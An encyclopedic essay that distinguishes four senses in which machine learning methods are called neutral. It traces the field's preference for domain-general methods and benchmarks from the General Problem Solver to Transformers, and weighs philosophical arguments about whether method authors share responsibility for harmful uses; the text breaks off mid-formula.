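# Are machine learning methods neutral? The norm of purpose-neutral research and its critics

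## Four meanings of "neutral" in machine learning research

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs, such as spam filters, translation systems and chatbots, by fitting them to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Much of the field's published work is methods research, which contributes a general technique rather than a system for a stated use. The technique may be an algorithm, a training procedure, a proof, or an architecture (the layout of a model's internal parts). By convention, a methods paper need not state what the method is for, and reviewers judge the paper without considering the method's uses. Disputes about this convention, the purpose-neutral norm, are hard to follow because "neutral" covers at least four different claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the rest.

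### Methods, applications and scores

NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, gives its authors two papers that illustrate the difference between a method and an application. *Segment Anything*, by Kirillov and colleagues, introduced a model that marks out the objects in an image. NeurIPS (2026) classes it as "General" because the paper doesn't use the needs of a real-world application to motivate or test the model. *Estimating Canopy Height at Scale*, by Pauls and colleagues, applies mostly existing models to one problem, estimating the height of forests. It analyses what makes that problem's data unusual and adapts the training to suit. NeurIPS classes this paper as "Use-Inspired".

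The forest problem also shows how training works. A researcher collects satellite pictures of places where someone has already measured the trees, then picks a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. Training means changing the parameters w so as to shrink the average error over the n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f_w(x_i), y_i)

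Here x_i is a picture, y_i is the measured height, and f_w(x_i) is the model's estimate. The loss function measures how bad a wrong estimate is. A model with enough parameters can memorise its examples, so a low training error proves little. Researchers therefore hold back some of the data, called the test set, and score the finished model on it. A good test score is evidence that the model will do well on new cases, provided they resemble the old ones.

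A benchmark is a dataset and a score that many groups use to rank their methods. The best known became ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that Deng and colleagues presented in 2009. In a methods paper, "better" usually means better on a benchmark. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), a close reading of 100 highly cited papers, reports that authors most often present a contribution by showing a better number than earlier work on some metric and dataset. Some reviewers regard beating every previous system as a requirement.

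### Why three conferences matter

Machine learning researchers publish their main results more at annual conferences than in journals. The three most important are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The first NeurIPS, in Denver in 1987, drew about 600 scientists and produced 90 papers. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track now, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. Submissions are rising quickly, and Hiemstra (2026), in a social media post, put the number for the next ICLR at 60,000.

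Other researchers decide which papers to accept, and reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. In 2025 NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers. It accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, about one in four. Universities and companies give acceptance heavy weight when they assess researchers, and reviewers come from the same community as authors. As Birhane and colleagues point out, authors therefore write to persuade those reviewers. Many authors will leave out anything the review form does not cover.

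### The four claims

People who call a machine learning method neutral may mean any of these:

- Domain independence: the method works in many fields of application, with little knowledge of any of them.
- The purpose-neutral norm: authors need not state a purpose, and reviewers judge the paper without one.
- Value-free design: designing and scoring the method takes no moral or social judgement.
- Moral neutrality: the method itself is neither good nor bad, so responsibility for harm lies with the people who use it.

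Anyone can test whether a method is domain-independent by trying it on new kinds of data. In practice, authors try a handful of datasets and, as Birhane and colleagues found, rarely justify the choice.

The purpose-neutral norm is a fact about how people behave, and the conferences' rules are fairly direct evidence of it. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers of "General" papers to look at soundness, clear writing, originality and significance. Significance includes whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use the ideas or build on them, but no criterion concerns what they would use them for. Reviewers of "Use-Inspired" papers, by contrast, must check that the use case is real and comes from the needs of people outside the conference. NeurIPS expects most submissions to be "General". At ICML, work driven by the needs of end-users is one of ten listed topics. ICML requires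 every author to discuss the social consequences of the paper, but it supplies a ready-made sentence for authors who see nothing in particular to discuss.

The purpose-neutral norm has limits, and it would be unfair to call it indifference. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The scale for overall scores mentions unaddressed ethical considerations. The handbook also gives, as an example of a clear ethics concern, a paper that fails to discuss its method's dual use, the capacity of the same research to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Read strictly, that last rule would apply to a great many methods papers. But under the accompanying criteria for "General" papers, an author can do well without mentioning a use. The norm is best understood as a default that holds until a reviewer sees a reason to depart from it.

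Value-free design is the claim that machine learning can meet a standard like the value-free ideal. This ideal, which philosophers of science have long debated, is the view that only epistemic values should influence scientific inference. Epistemic values are qualities, such as accuracy and consistency, that people prize because they think them a guide to truth. Moral neutrality, which has a separate literature, is the idea that a technology that can serve good or bad ends is harmful only through the ends people choose. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares machine learning benchmarks with IQ tests, distinguishes this idea from the question of what place ethical and political values have in good science. The paper connects moral neutrality with the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote about the politics of technology.

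Other writers draw different distinctions. Lampo, Mancarella and Piga (2020), in *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms*, distinguish any science's ties to its history and society from the programmer's choices inside an algorithm, which they think no technical progress can remove. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) examines the values of the discipline rather than those in particular models, for instance in the rise of deep learning over rival kinds of model. These distinctions are useful because a field could choose its problems for social or commercial reasons and still score each solution impartially. Evidence that money or fashion influences machine learning therefore does not by itself refute the idea of value-free design.

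### Why none follows from another

It takes one argument to get from the claim that a method works everywhere to the claim that it has no purpose of its own, and another to conclude that it is blameless. These arguments are easy to skip because each claim seems to follow from the one before.

A method that works in many domains need not be neutral in the other senses. An attack that recovers private records from trained models might work equally well on a hospital's model and a bank's, and that breadth is a reason to worry about it more. Breadth also doesn't determine what reviewers ask, since a conference could require a statement of purpose for even the most general algorithm. And someone still has to choose how to score a broad method. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 faces, 900 from one group of people and 100 from another. Method A gets 95% right in the larger group and 60% in the smaller,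 for a total of 915 correct answers. Method B gets 91% right in both, for a total of 910. A benchmark that counts every face equally ranks A higher, but people in the smaller group might well have chosen another way of counting, however many fields A and B work in. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers average over individual predictions in this way without discussing it.

Silence about purpose is even weaker evidence that a method is neutral in other ways. A paper can leave out what its method is for even when the method has only one use. Reviewers who never ask about uses still rely on scores that somebody designed, and failing to discuss a method's dangers at a conference doesn't make it safer.

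Value-free design can hold where the other claims fail. Errors in canopy height are measured in metres, and it takes little moral judgement to agree that an error of two metres is worse than an error of one. Yet the work serves a single field, and anyone who submits it as "Use-Inspired" must state the use and accept judgement on it. Weapons are an awkward case for moral neutrality. Engineers can measure the radius of a blast without any moral premise, but NeurIPS would still reject a paper whose main goal was to widen it, a rule that makes little sense if only users can be blamed.

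One can also defend moral neutrality while rejecting the other kinds. A spam filter does one job, and its makers advertise it for that job. Its threshold reflects a judgement about whether losing a real email is worse than reading junk. Someone could accept all this and still blame only the official who uses the filter to block opposition newsletters.

### Four methods, from general to specific

How plausible each claim is depends a good deal on the method.

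An optimiser is the procedure that changes a model's parameters during training. The simplest one, gradient descent, repeats a single step:

w_new = w_old − η · g

The gradient g is the direction in which the average error L grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The rule contains nothing specific to trees or words, and the same few lines of code can train a canopy-height model and a chatbot. Domain independence is therefore about as plausible here as anywhere, even if the best step size varies from task to task. The purpose-neutral norm also looks natural, since an honest statement of purpose would amount to little more than "training models". Value-free design is plausible for the update rule and for a proof that it converges, but less obvious for the experiments, where authors decide which tasks to speed up and whether to count electricity as a cost. The case for moral neutrality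 is also strongest here, because so many other people's decisions lie between an optimiser and any particular harm. An objector can still reply that making training cheaper also helps people who use models to do harm.

An image-representation method turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Other people can then build a small program that uses the lists to sort tumours, crops or faces. One common way of training such a method is to make it give similar lists to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar lists to different photographs. The designer has to decide which alterations should not matter. If a change of colour should not matter, the lists will carry less information about colour, which does no harm when telling dogs from cats but a lot when judging a rash. Domain independence is still plausible, at least among images. Authors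 can easily follow the purpose-neutral norm, as *Segment Anything* shows. Value-free design is harder to defend, because the decision about colour may be purely technical, but deciding whose photographs to collect, and whether to ask them, is not. Opinions will differ on moral neutrality, since a representation that is good enough for identifying leaves is often good enough for identifying faces.

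Training from human preferences is a way of adjusting a model to people's judgements, and chatbot developers rely on it. People compare two of the model's answers, A and B, and mark the better one. Researchers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Researchers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores. The formula does not depend on what the preferences are about. It works for article summaries or robot movements, so domain independence is again plausible, and authors can present the procedure as a general algorithm with no particular use. Value-free design is much less plausible, because somebody has to choose the raters, write their instructions and decide what happens when they disagree. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4),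 or about 0.41, and a model that simply maximises the score will give answer A every time, so the other 40% have no effect on what it says. This is majority rule, which is a social choice. Moral neutrality is more plausible than value-free design, because the same procedure will reward honest or manipulative answers, depending on what the people in charge ask the raters to reward.

Person re-identification is the task of recognising the same person across cameras. Given a picture from one camera, the system ranks pictures from other cameras by how likely they are to show the same person, and a typical benchmark score is the share of searches in which the top picture is correct. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) cites work on real-time video surveillance, and *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian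 Optimization* (2026) cites work on shops. The operation is the same in a shop and on a street, so domain independence holds only in a thin sense. The case for value-free design is weak too. A system scores well by finding people whether or not they wish to be found, and some researchers now make moral aims part of the design. The full title of *CityGuard* (2026), for example, describes its descriptors as "private" and its identity search across urban cameras as "bias-resilient". Moral neutrality is hardest to defend here, although a defender can point out that the same search finds a lost child or a protester.

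However, the purpose-neutral norm can apply to this method as fully as to an optimiser, because authors can leave out even an obvious purpose. Birhane and colleagues found influential papers on identifying people in images that never mention the well-studied harms of facial surveillance. Nearly all the papers in their sample did not mention any possible harms, and none explained why. The sample consists of heavily cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, so it shows what the field admired but not how authors write under the conferences' newer rules on social impact.

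Birhane and colleagues remark that explicit arguments for neutrality are rare, but that related ideas circulate in conversation: long-term effects are too hard to predict, social consequences lie outside a machine learning researcher's expertise, and critics should direct their complaints at whoever deploys a system with bad data. The first two are reasons for not asking authors about purpose, and the third is a version of moral neutrality. None of the three supports value-free design.

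## How machine learning came to prize methods that work in any field

Artificial intelligence researchers wanted methods that would work in any domain long before machine learning had its own conferences. In 1959 Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon described a program called the General Problem Solver. It could handle puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Part of the program contained rules of thumb for solving any problem, such as comparing the current position with the goal and looking for a move that reduces the difference. The rest described the objects and legal moves of the particular puzzle. Its creators called the program general because they could replace this description and keep the rules of thumb.

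The General Problem Solver did well where the rules were explicit, as in logic and some chess problems, but fields such as medicine have no comparable set of rules. *The logic of domains* (Ribes, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) recounts that within a few years the program had become a symbol of AI's narrowness. Simon still argued in 1973 that untidy real-world problems would require no new concepts or techniques.

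A group at Stanford brought back field-specific knowledge in Mycin, a 1970s "expert system" that identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. The program stored what specialists knew as if-then rules. Under one rule, if the patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism had probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism was a bacteroides.

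Part of Mycin could be used for other problems, because its developers had kept the doctors' medical rules separate from the computer scientists' procedure for reasoning with them. They later removed the rules and called what remained eMycin, for "empty Mycin". This took some work, because the code was full of references to "the patient", which the developers changed to "the case", and pieces of medical knowledge had got mixed into the reasoning procedure. Researchers then reused the procedure with new rules about lung tests, psychiatric drugs and structural engineering.

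### A partner for every field

Ribes and colleagues call this way of dividing the world the logic of domains. A domain is a field with its own problems, experts and data, such as medicine or geology. The other side of the division is a tool or technique that is independent of all the domains.

They describe three forms of this logic. AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s investigated domains, arguing about what a domain consisted of and whether medicine might have a logic of its own. In the 1980s software engineers tried to make the investigation routine. James Neighbors, for instance, proposed sending analysts to study travel agents, identify the operations that many agencies shared, and store reusable code for them. From the 1990s science policymakers took the division for granted and organised funding around it.

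After AI funding fell in the late 1980s, *Computing the Future*, a 1992 report to American policymakers, urged computer scientists to look for problems in other fields. The risk was that colleagues in those fields might treat them as technicians. The report rejected the distinction between basic and applied research in computing, and suggested that funders consider only proposals led jointly by computer scientists and people from another discipline. By 2016 the preference for breadth was explicit. When the US National Science Foundation invited proposals for institutes in the theory of data science, it told applicants that "foundational work should be broadly applicable" and warned that too narrow a focus on one domain might make a proposal uncompetitive.

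In *STS, Meet Data Science, Once Again*, Ribes (2019) writes that data science presents itself as a universal science, essential to all the others. *Computational Universalism, or, Attending to Relationalities at Scale* lists domain independence among the technical virtues of computing, where people treat the borders between fields as obstacles to overcome.

Ribes and colleagues say they are not writing a history, and they leave machine learning largely aside. They document what one funder told its applicants. From this we can reasonably infer, but not establish, that the same taste shaped what conference reviewers want from a methods paper, since many of the same academics apply for grants and review papers. No one has systematically tested the usual promise that computing and its partner fields both gain. Ribes and colleagues suspect that they often don't both gain, because a program that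 demonstrates a new idea needs much more work before a geologist can rely on it.

### A workshop, a repository and a contest

Machine learning acquired its own institutions in the 1980s. AI researchers who wanted programs to improve with experience held the first International Workshop on Machine Learning in 1981. In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) remark that the early papers seem to come from a different field, because they dealt with logic rather than fitting models to data.

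The field's first journal also began with several standards of merit. Its first editor, Pat Langley, asked for experimental, theoretical and psychological evaluation, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews. Authors often printed a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see how much data a method needed as well as how accurate it became.

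In 1987 David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. He wanted to compare his own methods with decision trees, a rival technique, and thought it ridiculous that nobody had provided such a service. The collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Aha chose a simple format in which each case is a list of attributes. The cases in the repository's most popular dataset are iris flowers. In the *Adult* dataset, they are nearly 50,000 people from the 1994 US census, with 14 attributes each, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. A program that can learn from one dataset can learn from the other almost unchanged. Because the datasets shared a format, users didn't have to remove field-specific concepts from their code, as the developers of eMycin had done with the concept of a patient.

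Speech researchers came to share data in a different way. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared speech recognition to schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funders mostly avoided the field. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried paying for measured results. Under what was called the common task method, the agency chose the task, held back some recordings, graded each team on how many words its program transcribed correctly, and required teams to share their methods. Koch and Peterson credit the programme manager Allen Sears with the idea, in 1985, and his colleague Charles Wayne with the first contest, in 1987. Hardt and Recht give the credit to Wayne, as do Orr and Kang (2024) in *AI as a Sport*.

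In the first contest, a Carnegie Mellon University system based on hand-written rules competed against a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly. The following year, more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

DARPA's contests were not purpose-neutral, because the agency picked problems with military or commercial uses. But researchers who entered did not have to defend those uses, since the agency had chosen them. The practice began as a way for a funder to impose a purpose, and it later made it easy to leave purpose out of a paper.

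### How a score takes the place of a use

A benchmark lets researchers leave questions about use out of their papers one at a time, starting when somebody chooses the data. TIMIT, the speech collection that came out of DARPA's programme, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Most worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and all were native speakers of American English. Those choices determine what "recognising speech" will mean. Later researchers can download the recordings without asking who will talk to the finished system.

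The split into training and test data comes next. Engineers usually judge a program by whether it does its job for the people who need it. With a test set, researchers instead judge it by its results on held-back examples, and a student can run the test in an afternoon without meeting a user.

The metric then turns each result into a number. For m test cases, accuracy is

A(f) = (1/m) · (number of cases where f(x_i) = y_i)

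The formula needs only the model's answers and the right answers, though choosing a metric may always require a value judgement. DARPA's word count was crude, as everyone involved knew, because it took no account of which words mattered to the meaning. But it settled an argument between two schools that years of debate had not.

Finally, a leaderboard ranks the results. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits released in the 1990s, had an informal leaderboard on the website of Yann LeCun, one of its creators. In February 1999, a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0%, a method that copies the label of the most similar known digits had 5.0%, a support vector machine (a method with a strong mathematical theory behind it) had 1.1%, and the best neural network had 0.7%. Anyone can see from these figures which method won, without knowing whether the digits came from envelopes, cheques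 or tax forms.

According to Koch and Peterson, papers gradually came to need record scores rather than theoretical novelty to get into a leading venue, though a record score alone was not enough. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced learning curves.

Papers and participants' recollections document the contests, datasets and dates well, but the claim that benchmarks led reviewers to stop asking about purpose is an inference. None of these histories describes a time when reviewers regularly asked what a learning algorithm was for. The purpose-neutral norm might have come from mathematics and statistics even if DARPA had never held a contest, because researchers in both disciplines publish general results without naming a use, and the learning theory of the 1980s and 1990s drew on both. Benchmarks more likely helped the norm spread to experimental papers, which offer no theorem and so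 must be judged on something else.

### Two cultures, and complaints from inside

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the new outlook its best-known defence in 2001, in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". In the first culture, statisticians assume that the data come from a process of a particular form, such as

y = b_0 + b_1·x_1 + b_2·x_2 + noise

Statisticians in the first culture estimate the numbers b and interpret them, for instance as the effect of a drug. In the second culture, people treat the process that generates the data as unknown and look for any function that predicts y well on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought this had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions. The second culture suits domain independence much better, because a statistician has to know something about drugs and patients to defend the equation above,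 but not to judge a function by its test score.

Some people went further and concluded that machine learning lets scientists do without theory. Andrews (2025) argues that this is a mistake, because any method of generalising from examples needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get started. In the iris data, for example, somebody chose to measure petals rather than the time of day, and that choice drew on some knowledge of botany. A method may look independent of a field partly because people who know the field prepared the data.

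Some machine learning researchers criticized the field's benchmarks early on. At a 1995 ICML workshop, Lorenza Saitta objected that the UCI repository let researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms. Langley, who had encouraged the turn to experiments, expressed regrets in a 2011 essay, "The Changing Science of Machine Learning". He thought the field had narrowed to tasks that could be scored on shared datasets, chiefly classification, and had lost interest in richer kinds of learning and in human psychology.

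While Langley worried about the science, Kiri Wagstaff, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worried about practical use. Her "Machine Learning that Matters" (2012) attacks the purpose-neutral norm more directly. She reviewed the papers from ICML 2011 and found that more than a third of those with experiments used UCI data, but only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. She also pointed out that the meaning of a score depends on the task. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for sorting irises, but deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would call for 99% or more. Wagstaff wanted researchers to keep measuring, but to measure effects outside machine learning, such as money saved, and to follow their methods until somebody used them.

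### One kind of model, then one model

At the time, neural networks were one family of methods among several. For about 25 years, researchers had used benchmarks while still working with a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models (which use probabilities explicitly) were each popular for a time. That changed after the 2012 ImageNet contest, which a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best earlier result.

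Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four contests with neural networks in the sixteen months before ImageNet's 2012 contest. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* attributes the greater influence of the ImageNet result to scale. ImageNet's 2010 contest had about 1.46 million images, against 19,737 in the established contest, PASCAL VOC. Suppose model A gets 80% right after 1,000 examples and 85% after a million, while model B gets 60% and then 95%. Which model is better depends on how many examples a fair test should supply, and so does whether the 2012 result showed that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was better. After 2012 more and more researchers assumed that a fair test should supply a great many examples, along with the computing power to use them. The computation behind landmark results, which had been doubling every two years, began to double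 every three or four months.

Deep learning therefore won on ImageNet partly because the test conditions favoured it, and those conditions do not hold everywhere. A hospital with 300 records of a rare disease may be better off with model A. But the test did not create deep learning's success. Neural networks went on to do well in speech, translation and protein structure prediction, as one would expect if the method that won on ImageNet were broadly useful.

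To measure what happened to the alternatives, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches. Work on deep learning began to grow rapidly in 2013. Work on the other four stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an epistemic monoculture, a research community with one dominant approach, one dominant value (predictive accuracy) and a handful of powerful organisations. Their interviews suggest that it lasts because an author who needs a record score is safest making small changes to the method that holds the current record. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because some improvement was guaranteed.

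The paper counts show when the change happened but not why, since they would look much the same if researchers had simply noticed that deep learning was the better method. Koch and Peterson themselves say that, besides benchmarks, the change required graphics chips, data from the internet and money from companies such as Google and Facebook. They decline to say whether a monoculture is a worse way of producing knowledge.

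The narrowing went further in 2017, when researchers at Google published the Transformer, an architecture that can relate every element of its input to every other. The elements may be words or patches of an image, so a single design can serve fields that used to have their own. But the computation it needs grows faster than the length of the input. A passage of 1,000 words has a million pairings and one of 2,000 words has four million, whereas the computation needed by older designs for text grew only in proportion to length. Koch and Peterson also report that Transformers were harder to interpret, and they see essentially no major innovation in network design between 2017 and 2021.

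Until then, a general method still had to learn each task separately, from examples that somebody had collected for that task. Koch and Peterson trace the solution to work at Google in 2013, which showed that models learn useful regularities from exercises as simple as predicting the next word. Such exercises need no human labels, so developers could train one model on enormous amounts of text and then adapt it to particular jobs. The trained system is now general, as well as the method for training it, so its developer may be unable to list its uses. Newell and Simon had wanted a general program of this sort, though they expected to get it by working out how people think.

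### What shared scores are good for

Early work on handwriting recognition shows why the case for judging methods by a common score is strong. Around 1960 Woody Bledsoe and a colleague reported that their method recognised 78.4% of handwritten characters. At Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky tried it on their own collection of 36 characters from each of 50 writers, and it got 19.6% right. Without common data, nobody could say what Bledsoe's 78.4% meant. Bledsoe asked for the Bell Labs punch cards, trained on 40 writers, tested on the other ten and reported an error rate of about 60%. Another researcher used the same split and reduced the error rate to 41.7%, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%. Each result built on the one before, and anyone who doubted a result could request the cards.

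Scores also helped people without connections, because a result on a test set does not depend on who supervised the researcher. In the decades before the contests, DARPA gave large grants to a small circle. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems and a student of Simon's, recalled that students of a few famous men were "in". Programme managers who could not follow the technical work judged it partly by how nervous the speaker seemed. When Netflix offered a million dollars in 2006 to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10%, more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, including hobbyists.

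The Netflix Prize also shows that a score may be a poor measure of usefulness. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company had started streaming and cared less about how many stars people gave a film than about what they kept watching. Openness depends on how much it costs to compete. Outsiders could afford punch cards and postage, but a record may now require thousands of processors, which few people can pay for.

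There is a statistical worry as well. If researchers keep adjusting their models after looking at test scores, they may end up fitting the test. For k models chosen without any knowledge of the test set, a standard bound says that with 95% probability every score on n test cases lies within

√( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

of the model's true accuracy. With 10,000 cases that is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 2.3 for a thousand. But the guarantee collapses if people choose models in the light of earlier scores. Hardt and Recht give a recipe for cheating: generate many models that guess at random between two answers, keep those that happen to score above 50% on the test set, and let them vote. With a thousand such models and 10,000 cases the vote will score about 57%, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

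Popular test sets have remained useful for ranking models after tens of thousands of evaluations, even though so much reuse should have made them worthless. Researchers tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, following the original procedures. Every model did worse on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old test also tended to do better on the new one. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite breaking the statisticians' rule that test data should be locked away.

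A benchmark can therefore show which of two models is better without reliably predicting how often either will be right elsewhere. The best way to rank models can even differ from the best way to measure them carefully. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that, when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for ranking is to collect a single noisy label for each example. Researchers there also proved that progress can stall after a few rounds on "dynamic" benchmarks, which add harder examples as models improve. Neither result shows whether a test represents the ability it is named after. Orr and Kang point to a dataset for training language models that turned out to contain test questions from GLUE, a benchmark of "general language understanding", so a high score on GLUE might reflect memory.

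These arguments support common tests, but they don't require papers to leave out their purpose. A paper can report a score on shared data and also say who needs the method and what could go wrong. Leaving the purpose out needs a separate defense, which is that nobody can foresee what a general method will be good for. History gives this argument some support. The kind of statistical model that won DARPA's contest dated from the 1960s, but it took two decades for enough data and computing power to become available. The chips that made deep learning practical were designed for video games. A reviewer who had insisted on a convincing use might have rejected good work. That is a reason not to reject a paper for lacking a stated purpose, but it doesn't justify omitting a purpose the author knows.

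## The argument that methods are morally neutral

Machine learning researchers rarely spell out the argument that their methods are morally neutral. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. A method can serve good ends and bad ones.
2. Its author does not choose between them.
3. Its author cannot foresee them either.
4. If the author did not publish the method, somebody else soon would.
5. So responsibility for any harm lies with the users.

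The conclusion follows only if we assume that just one party can be responsible for a harm. People rarely assume this in other cases. If a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in, the burglar is guilty, but the tenants still have a complaint against the landlord. Even without that assumption, the premises, if true, could reduce an author's share of responsibility, perhaps to almost nothing, so each is worth examining.

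### Whether tools have values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality of technology in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. Objects can't endorse anything, so on this view they have no values. Anyone who inspects a bridge or its plans will find materials and dimensions, but no values. Pitt adds that a complicated object involves so many people, with so many aims, that talking about "its" values would tell us very little.

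Pitt was answering Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black people who depended on buses to reach the beach. The story is doubtful. Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the rules already banned buses from the parkways and that other roads led to the beach. Even if the story were true, Pitt could attribute the prejudice to Moses rather than to the bridges.

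Winner's example of the tomato harvester is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone having a bad motive, and Winner did not think anyone had plotted the loss of growers and jobs that followed. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s.

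Some learning methods also favour the largest users. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the algorithms of 2012 to 2023 cut the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 20 for someone training a tiny model, and about 3,360 for someone with a large 2023 computing budget. The second figure is rough because it is extrapolated from small experiments. If the pattern is right, researchers who only wanted to improve accuracy gave the most help to the organisations with the most chips. Pitt can accept all this, since he only denies that the algorithms contain values. But his thesis doesn't address what a method will do and for whom, which an author needs to know to judge whether publishing it is harmless.

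Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes take a middle position in "Can Technology Embody Values?" (2014). They argue that an object embodies a value if it was designed for that value and its designed properties can help achieve it in suitable circumstances. A Dutch sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does prevent them. It does not embody recreation just because it also makes a pleasant cycle path. This definition answers Pitt's question about where the values are, since anyone can check what the designers wanted and whether the design helps. It is awkward to apply to methods research, however, because a paper that omits its purpose also omits the evidence of whether the method was designed for anything beyond a higher score.

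The definition also excludes side effects, which most critics worry about. Ratti and Russo address these in *Science and Values*, arguing that scientific concepts and methods can promote some values at the expense of others, whatever the scientists intended. They write "promote" rather than "cause" because other factors also affect whether anyone endorses the value. One of their examples is mainstream economics, which for a long time did not count housewives' work as labour. An economist could adopt that definition of labour for convenience, without any opinion about housewives, and still make housewives' work easier for governments to ignore.

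In "When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things" (2014), David Morrow takes neutrality to mean, roughly, that an innovation can do harm on balance only if its users have vicious preferences. He argues that this is false, because a technology that makes an act easier or less expensive can create a collective action problem among decent people.

Suppose that ten shops on a street could each earn an extra $100 a week by using cameras to track customers from visit to visit. Customers dislike being tracked, and each shop that does it costs the street $150 a week in lost trade, or $15 per shop. If the software costs $120 a week, no shop will buy it. If a better method cuts the price to $20, each shop gains 100 − 20 − 15 = $65 a week by buying it, whatever the others do. Once all ten have bought it, each is 20 + 150 − 100 = $70 a week worse off than before, and customers are tracked, which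 they dislike. No shopkeeper wants to hurt anyone. A defender of neutrality can fairly blame the city for not regulating cameras, but doing so concedes that harm doesn't require a bad user.

Boaz Miller stresses in "Is Technology Value-Neutral?" (2021) that objects last, so whatever they make easy or difficult tends to stay that way after their designers have moved on. Code may last longer than a physical structure such as a bridge if anyone can copy it.

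A method can serve both good and bad ends, but this is a weak premise because it holds whether one in a thousand of the method's uses is harmful or 999 are.

### Who chooses the use

The usual argument for blaming only the user of a method is that the user chose freely. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), observed that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the resulting harm. If a locksmith teaches a class and one of the students commits a burglary, we don't blame the locksmith.

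We do blame a locksmith who gives a private lesson to someone asking about a particular house, because the locksmith knows how the lesson will probably be used. The blame also depends on how much the lesson helped and whether it had many other uses.

Researchers who develop methods do affect all of these when they choose the task, the property to improve, and whether to release working code. One example is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an object detection program that Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced in 2016. It draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, report that on one common measure their third version matched the accuracy of another program, RetinaNet (57.9 against 57.5), but took 51 milliseconds per image instead of 198. At that speed it can process about 20 pictures a second rather than five, which matters a great deal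 to anyone following a moving object. They also put the code online.

Redmon and Farhadi chose to make tracking things fast and cheap, which is a very general choice about use, though they left others to decide what to track. An author therefore has less control over how a method is used than a user does, but more than the neutrality argument allows. Each author's share of that control is even harder to assign when several teams each build one part of a system.

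### What an author can foresee

An author who calls the uses of a method unforeseeable may mean that nobody can predict a particular use, which is usually true. They may instead mean that nobody can predict the average effect, which is a much stronger claim and often false. An insurer can't predict which of its customers will crash their cars next year, but it can set a premium because it only needs to know roughly how many will.

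The average effect of better general methods is that people get the same capability for less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to F, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

C = k · ln(F) + b

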